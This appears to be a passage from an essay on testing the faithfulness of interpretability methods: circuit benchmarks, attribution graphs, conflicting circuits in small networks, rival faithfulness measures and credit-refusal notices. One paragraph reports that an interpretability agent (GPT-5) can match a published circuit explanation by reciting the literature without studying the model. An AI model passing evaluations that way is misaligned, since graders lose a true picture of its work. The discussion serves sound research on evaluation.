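Integrated gradients, which take several steps between the two activations instead of one, did best on average. Exact patching was nearly perfect on GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, much worse on Qwen-2.5 and worse than random at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that its long running time had forced them to use fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can misjudge the effect of removing many together. Whatever the cause, its success on the best-studied model and task did not reliably predict its results elsewhere.

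The circuits that a person could hope to read are small, and these affect the scores in the table least, so a low score is weak evidence about them. Circuits with up to 2% of the connections cover such a small part of the size range that they could recover nothing and add only about 0.03 to the distance. By comparison, a method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained the whole model would score about 0.75, roughly the same as random choice, because the benchmark draws a straight line between the measurements at 50% and 100%.

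The benchmark's other track tests claims about what an activation represents. One hypothesis is that a model adds numbers by carrying the one. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0. If the researchers have found where the model stores the carry, copying that activation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps in which the model's output matches the hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind such tests. It treats an explanation as a simpler algorithm that should faithfully summarise the model's computation.

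For the easier science questions, the hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. In the best layers, swapping the position worked 88% of the time in Gemma-2 and 84% in Llama-3.1. For the carry, the best scores were only 44% and 65%. A low score may mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place or that the model doesn't carry the one, and the score doesn't show which.

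The best method overall, distributed alignment search, uses the hypothesis to learn which directions in the activations to swap. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people can often interpret, did no better than the model's raw activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition built on the benchmark. In the circuit track, combining several methods and filtering out parts whose contribution was unstable improved results. In the other track, methods that could learn non-linear features did substantially better. Such flexible methods can more easily create a match between the model and the hypothesis, so some of the improvement may reflect the method rather than the model.

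A published circuit also becomes less useful as an answer key over time. Some researchers now use language models as agents that run interpretability experiments, and one way to grade an agent is to compare its explanation with a published one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including its name mover heads. The answer refers to heads "reported" in earlier work and wrongly attributes that work to Anthropic. An agent that can recite the literature may match the published explanation without having discovered anything about the model it is studying.

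### How Anthropic checks its attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains single outputs instead of whole tasks. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers. It has millions of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, and only a few are active at a time. An attribution graph then shows how the active features influence one another and the output on one prompt. Because the graph describes the replacement, the researchers have to check that the original model works the same way.

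The simplest check is to run the replacement model by itself. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. The test included only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text.

The graphs come from an adjusted version of the replacement model, which adds back the replacement's errors for the given prompt and fixes the attention weights at their original values. These adjustments guarantee that its output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence for the graph. It is more useful to measure how much of the output depends on the added errors, which appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret.

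Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a model's computation their graphs explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the input words. The completeness score is more lenient, giving partial credit to nodes that receive most of their input from features. In one representative graph, the replacement score was 0.61, with errors accounting for the other 39% of the influence, and the completeness score was 0.80. People can't read the full graphs, and pruning them leaves out more of the computation. For a prompt about an acronym, pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, and pruning it to 27 nodes lowered completeness to 0.58.

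The researchers used perturbation experiments to test the graph against the original model. When they suppressed a feature, its influence in the graph predicted the effects on other features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the adjusted replacement model and the original. The effects in the two models pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Short steps in a graph are therefore better supported than long chains.

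Individual cases show both successes and gaps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the feature for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so the last digit changed and the size stayed about the same, as the graph implies. The new last digit matches that of 9 + 9, but the researchers warn against reading much into this, because suppressing the 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict. A model that adds by several rough methods at once need not store a carry anywhere, which might also explain the weak results for the carry in *MIB*, though those came from other models.

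The graphs show what information attention moved between words, but not why the model attended to those words. The perturbation experiments used to check the graphs also hold attention fixed. When the model completes an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends. If so, the experiments would miss its influence too. For each group of features in this example, the researchers also chose the range of layers where suppression had the largest effect on the output, which makes a positive result easier to get.

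Making a graph easier to read can also make it less accurate. The replacement model can merge a computation that the original model repeats over many layers into one feature. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with separate features for each layer showed features for the city and for Denmark reinforcing one another in sequence. The merged version did not show this reinforcement. The researchers acknowledge that the original model may work this way. If it does, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism, even though each of its features makes sense. The same team has reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

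### Many circuits that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained networks small enough that they could list every possible explanation. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are true. It could also check whether the first input is true and the second false, or the reverse.

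The researchers deleted different parts of the network and found 85 remaining circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, consistent with the values the neurons took. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 places that gave perfect results under the kind of swap that *MIB* uses, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

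The 85 circuits are less worrying than the conflicting algorithms. The test kept any circuit that was sufficient by itself, and a network with spare capacity will contain several. Many of them would probably fail Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which also compares the circuit with the full network after further knockouts. The conflicting algorithms, however, are incompatible accounts of the computation in one unchanged network, whereas Jain and Wallace's adversarial attention weights were never the original model's weights.

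On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss at length, an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it, so it doesn't matter if several explanations do so equally well. They cite a dispute over distributed alignment search, in which critics argued that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways. Defenders replied, in part, that people can still use the resulting explanations to predict and control the model. That is a fair defence of a tool for controlling models, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a model reached its output by a particular algorithm, since a rival algorithm may predict the same outputs.

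Another reply is that networks with a handful of neurons are nothing like language models. Méloux and colleagues accept the difference but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They prefer stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out.

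Recent work also favours judging an explanation by several criteria. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats circuit discovery and causal verification as separate topics and proposes a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about mechanisms. Separate scores would at least keep readers from mistaking a faithful circuit for a complete one, or a well-placed circuit for a correctly interpreted one. But extra tests can rule out more candidate explanations only if they differ in kind from the earlier tests. The 159 placements in the XOR network already agree with the network under every swap of their variables, so more swaps of the same sort would eliminate none of them.

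## What a pass or a failure establishes

A component test and a whole-decision test of the same explanation can produce four combinations of results. For attention weights, these combinations usually mean the following.

| Component test | Whole-decision test | Usual reading | A model that fits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The weights rank both representations and words correctly, under the conditions tested | The two-word model without the swap and with most of the weight on "dreadful" |
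| Pass | Fail | Earlier layers mixed the words | Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent gender classifier, which moved the pronouns' information to other positions |
| Fail | Pass | The word ranking is right by coincidence, or the component test used a poor intervention | Case B of the two-word model, where two errors cancel |
| Fail | Fail | The weights do not rank importance as claimed | Pruthi and colleagues' gender classifier without an encoder, where a tiny weight on a pronoun had a huge effect |

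Passing both tests supports a claim about one model, one kind of text, one intervention and one measure of the output. It is weak evidence about a retrained copy of the model or other kinds of text. Separate pass rates can also overstate how often a method passes both tests. If attention passes each test on 80% of texts, it may pass both on as few as 60%, because it can fail the two tests on different texts.

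When attention passes the component test but fails the whole-decision test, mixing is the first thing to suspect. But the whole-decision test may also be flawed, for example because deleting words produced strange texts. Measuring how much each word influences each representation helps distinguish these explanations. If every representation depends almost entirely on its own word, mixing can't be the cause. Circuits can show the same pair of results for a different reason. A head can pass a patching test while the circuit that contains it fails a completeness test because the researchers missed other parts.

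Passing only the whole-decision test is the oddest result. It could be a coincidence, in which case it should disappear on new texts. The intervention could also be poor, which should show up when the erasure is done differently, for example without rescaling the weights or after removing the backup heads that take over from a missing one. Finally, a head may reliably attend to the important words although its own output contributes nothing, a possibility familiar from the AT2 method. Such a head would pass the whole-decision test on new texts too.

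Failing both tests defeats the claim that attention weights rank importance, but it doesn't rule out every use of them. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention fails as an importance ranking but "may yet be interpretable in other ways", and a developer can still use a heat map to choose which words to erase. Redundant evidence can spoil both tests at once, so one should check for it before giving up on the claim.

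### Why failures usually tell more

The component test is easy for attention to pass when the researcher erases a single item and rescales, so a bad ranking can pass and a good one should rarely fail. Suppose, for example, that a researcher starts out 50% confident that a component claim is true.

| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
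|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient test | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Strict test that redundancy often spoils | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

With the lenient test, a pass raises confidence by 11 points and a failure lowers it by 39. With the strict test, a pass raises it by 25 points and a failure lowers it by only 17. So a failure is more informative than a pass only where true claims seldom fail. But true claims can fail. Knocking out three name mover heads in GPT-2 small together barely changed the output, although they had been contributing the most to it.

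The asymmetry also does not hold when the test rests on a doubtful assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg find that several published disproofs assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make identical decisions. The assumption seems false in general, because two networks can compute XOR by different steps, and a faithful method should then explain them differently. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumption to organise the literature and leave its merits for later discussion.

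They also identify the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. Heat maps and most erasure tests rely on this assumption, but it fails when evidence is redundant. They say they do not necessarily endorse it.

How much a failure proves depends on how strong the claim was. The component claim, read literally, covers every pair of items in every text, so a single pair ranked in the wrong order refutes it, even if the two effects differ by 0.001. Hardly anyone who uses a heat map needs a claim that strong.

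### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg object that researchers treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and then show, by counterexample, that one method after another lacks it. They expect this to continue indefinitely, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means it must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for criteria that would let researchers say when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

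The argument that explanations can't be strictly faithful because they lose information seems right for an explanation meant to give the model's whole reasoning. It is weaker for modest claims, such as "Erasing this sentence changes the label", which can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the computation. Some of the trouble with strict faithfulness may therefore come from overly broad claims, and narrowing them would help as much as relaxing the standard.

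Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness either by model and task or by region of the input space, down to single inputs. Grading by model and task allows for a method that might be good enough for film reviews but not for question answering. Grading by region suits Jain and Wallace's diabetes classifiers, where a single grade would average over two different results: changing the attention weights disrupted the positive predictions but often left the negative ones unchanged.

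Neither approach says how much is enough, and Jacovi and Goldberg leave that as a challenge to the field. Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a method passes on $n$ randomly chosen texts without a single failure, the highest failure rate $r$ that remains plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A single failure disproves a claim that something always holds. Passing on 300 texts is compatible with a failure rate of one in 100, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 texts with no failures.

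How much errors matter also depends on their consequences. A developer looking for bugs can tolerate heat maps that are wrong one time in ten, because a wrong lead only wastes an afternoon. A judge reading one defendant's explanation can't do much with the same error rate unless somebody can tell whether that explanation is wrong. Grading single inputs is therefore more useful than it may sound, but it is also harder, because there is only one text to test.

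A pass or a failure applies only to the measure used. Two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, in which case a threshold set for one can't be applied to the other.

### Opposite rankings without any error

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. It demands that an explanation be accurate about the model, but leaves open what the explanation says. To turn the requirement into a test, one has to make three choices:

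- **What the explanation claims.** A set of highlighted words may claim that the label depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it.
- **Which comparisons bear on the claim.** The tester may remove words, blur them, or replace them with values from another input, singly or together.
- **How to combine the results.** Most measures take an average over the comparisons, and some take a correlation.

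Rewriting eight published measures in these terms makes small differences between them visible. Comprehensiveness and the prediction gap, for example, both involve disturbing the top-ranked items and measuring how the model's score changes. Any change raises the prediction gap, but only a fall in the score raises comprehensiveness. So if removing a word makes the model *more* confident in its label, the explanation does better on the prediction gap and worse on comprehensiveness.

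An artificial example in the paper shows how much the verdicts can differ. A model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 by itself lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Three explanations assign importance values to the features, and each explanation is evaluated on infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity is the average squared error from using the importance values to predict the effects of removing features, here one at a time. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's top two features.

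| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure. The one in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two measures. When only features 1 and 2 are kept, the score is just 1. Removing either feature 3 or feature 4 has little effect, but removing both lowers the score by 19, because each can mostly compensate for the loss of the other.

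### One correct criterion, or several

A more familiar view is that one criterion is correct and the others measure it badly. This view has some support, since deleting words creates strange inputs, samples are too small, and researchers use remedies such as retraining because they regard these as measurement errors. If such errors caused all the disagreement, better measurement should make the criteria converge.

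Measurement error cannot explain the conflicting rankings in the example with four features, because every number is exact and no input is unfamiliar in any sense that matters to the calculation. Shanklin and colleagues also point out that their reconstructions preserve each measure's ranking of explanations exactly, so the differences come from the quantities being measured, not from how well anyone computes them. They acknowledge that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, might count as either specification or measurement, depending on the setting.

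A defender of a single criterion could still argue that only one of these quantities deserves to be called faithfulness. Perhaps a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation, regardless of how the score changes. Shanklin and colleagues would class this as a dispute about the concept itself. They reply that the measures they studied already share a standard, since each checks a claim against the model's scores. But this is partly a result of their framework, which only admits measures that compare scores on different inputs. It excludes retraining, and as it stands it would also exclude Serrano and Smith's erasures and the knockouts used to test circuits, because both change the inside of the model.

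The argument is convincing for rankings of input words, the only case it is meant to cover. Whether it holds for mechanisms is less clear. Two incompatible algorithms can predict the same outputs, so a better specification of "accurate about behaviour" would not settle which one the network runs. A component test still requires the three choices. Serrano and Smith had to choose whether to rescale and whether to measure divergence or decision flips, and each choice can change the verdict.

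If we accept several criteria as legitimate, a company could try all eight and report the one its explanations pass. Choosing a criterion for reasons that do not depend on the results protects against this. Shanklin and colleagues look for such reasons in the setting where people will use the explanation.

### Reasons for refusing credit

When a US lender refuses credit, it must give the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing these reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history. To calculate each factor's share, it uses a method called baseline Shapley, which switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's and averages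 each factor's effect on the score over every possible order. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

The rules come from Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. In the version online in August 2026, its official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be accurate and settles several other points:

- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, and must name a factor even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.
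- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- No fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help.

The commentary also makes a distinction similar to the one between claims about a component and claims about the whole decision. A lender may have to disclose the key factors behind an applicant's credit score, which is one input to the decision, but doing so does not satisfy the separate duty to give specific reasons for the refusal.

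These duties remain in force despite some recent regulatory changes. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the CFPB withdrew two circulars in 2025, including one that had confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. A final rule of 22 April 2026, listed on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results alone. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the notification requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

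A refusal notice explains why the lender refused instead of approving, and it is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short. Both points favour using someone who only just qualified as the reference profile. The Wells Fargo procedure permits this, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on each measure, and an applicant could fall far below that and still be approved.

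The official text suggests the same but does not require it. It describes two acceptable methods for credit-scoring systems and allows others that give substantially similar results. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely passed, and the other compares them with the average among all applicants. The two can differ on which factor has the largest shortfall, and a lender could put either factor first and comply. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for payment history and 10 for time at the current address. If people who barely passed average 30 and 14, the shortfall is larger for payment history (10 points against 4). If all applicants average 32 and 24, it is larger for time at the address (14 points against 12).

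The setting gives much less guidance about factors that interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) together raise the risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone. Delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. The next table extends the example to two other notices and two other ways of judging them.

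| Reasons named | Average Shapley share | Fall in risk score if both are corrected | Rise in risk score from these two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency, short history | 2.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Short history, high utilisation | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The procedure's choice ranks first on the Shapley measure and on the last column, which works like sufficiency. On the middle column, which works like comprehensiveness, it ranks below delinquency and short history. The difference could matter to the applicant. If the score was 6 above the limit, the applicant would still be refused after correcting delinquency and inquiries, but would be approved after correcting delinquency and the short history. And if the utilisation figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

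That counts against the Shapley ranking if notices exist to help people find errors and improve their applications. But judging each factor by the effect of correcting it alone fails when two factors are bad and either one is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one changes nothing, so neither is assigned any of the penalty, whereas the Shapley calculation would divide it between them. The regulation doesn't settle which approach to use, because it never defines "principal" in terms of shares or corrections. With only four factors the lender could list them all, but real models have more.

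A lender that adopts the Shapley ranking can't also use it to check its notices, because the notice the procedure selects gets the top score by construction. An auditor would need a measure the procedure did not optimise, and would have to defend that choice too. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of score and the rule for combining results in this case to future work, so even their worked example specifies only part of a test.

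### Four families of methods against scientific standards

Some researchers judge methods more broadly, by whether they produce claims that science can use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a May 2026 position paper by Lee, Liu and colleagues, calls for claims with three properties. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small disturbances, and predictive if it describes what the model will do in untested conditions.

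| Family of methods | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which reach their output through concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains a small classifier to read information from a model's activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The case against sparse autoencoders is the most developed. Lee and colleagues cite a study that found a feature for refusing requests in activations from chat conversations, but the feature did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. They also explain why a finding can look solid and still be ambiguous. If every doctor in a translation model's training data is male and every male is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word might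 detect doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. The two readings fit the training data equally well, so distinguishing them requires testing their different predictions on new sentences.

The three crosses for attention are harder to accept. Lee and colleagues draw on an earlier criticism that heat maps often serve to build intuitions without making any claim that could be refuted. That is true of much practice, but attention can support falsifiable claims when someone states them. The component claim is an inequality that an erasure can contradict, and Serrano and Smith's erasures did contradict it. Attention is also sometimes reproducible, since retraining left the weights surprisingly stable on one of Wiegreffe and Pinter's datasets. Lee and colleagues give no scoring procedure, so another researcher could not repeat their ratings, which are best read as an informed opinion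 about how people currently use these methods.

### What a test report must state

Others can check a conclusion about faithfulness only if the report gives enough detail for them to repeat the test and see which choices led to that conclusion. The right-hand column gives these details for one of Serrano and Smith's experiments.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence with the most attention matters more to the label than another sentence does |
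| Model and data | Sentence-level classifier with a recurrent encoder, on Yahoo Answers test questions |
| Intervention | Set one sentence's weight to zero, rescale the rest, and leave the encoder's output unchanged |
| Measure | Whether the top class changes |
| Comparison | A different sentence, picked at random |
| Rule for combining results | Share of texts in which exactly one of the two erasures changes the class |
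| Results | Only the top sentence 8.7%, only the random one 1.3%, both 0.5%, neither 89.6% |
| Standard for a pass | The top sentence's figure should be much larger, and the random one's "close to zero" |

Reports leave the last item vague more often than any other, and this example does too. Serrano and Smith say what they expect to see, which many studies don't, but they set no limit, so a reader can't tell whether 1.3% is close enough to zero. Setting a limit before the test, and giving a reason for it, would settle that.

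A report should also include three details when they apply. It should list the texts the researchers excluded, because leaving out every text whose label never changed can make a ranking look more decisive than it is. It should say whether the explanation method was fitted or filtered with the same intervention the test uses, as with AT2 and the game-playing explanations. If a company is testing its own model, the report should state the training objective, because penalizing attention to certain words can produce a heat map that shows little attention to them even though the model still depends on them.

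Results for individual texts are worth publishing too, because readers can then calculate summaries other than the one the researchers chose.
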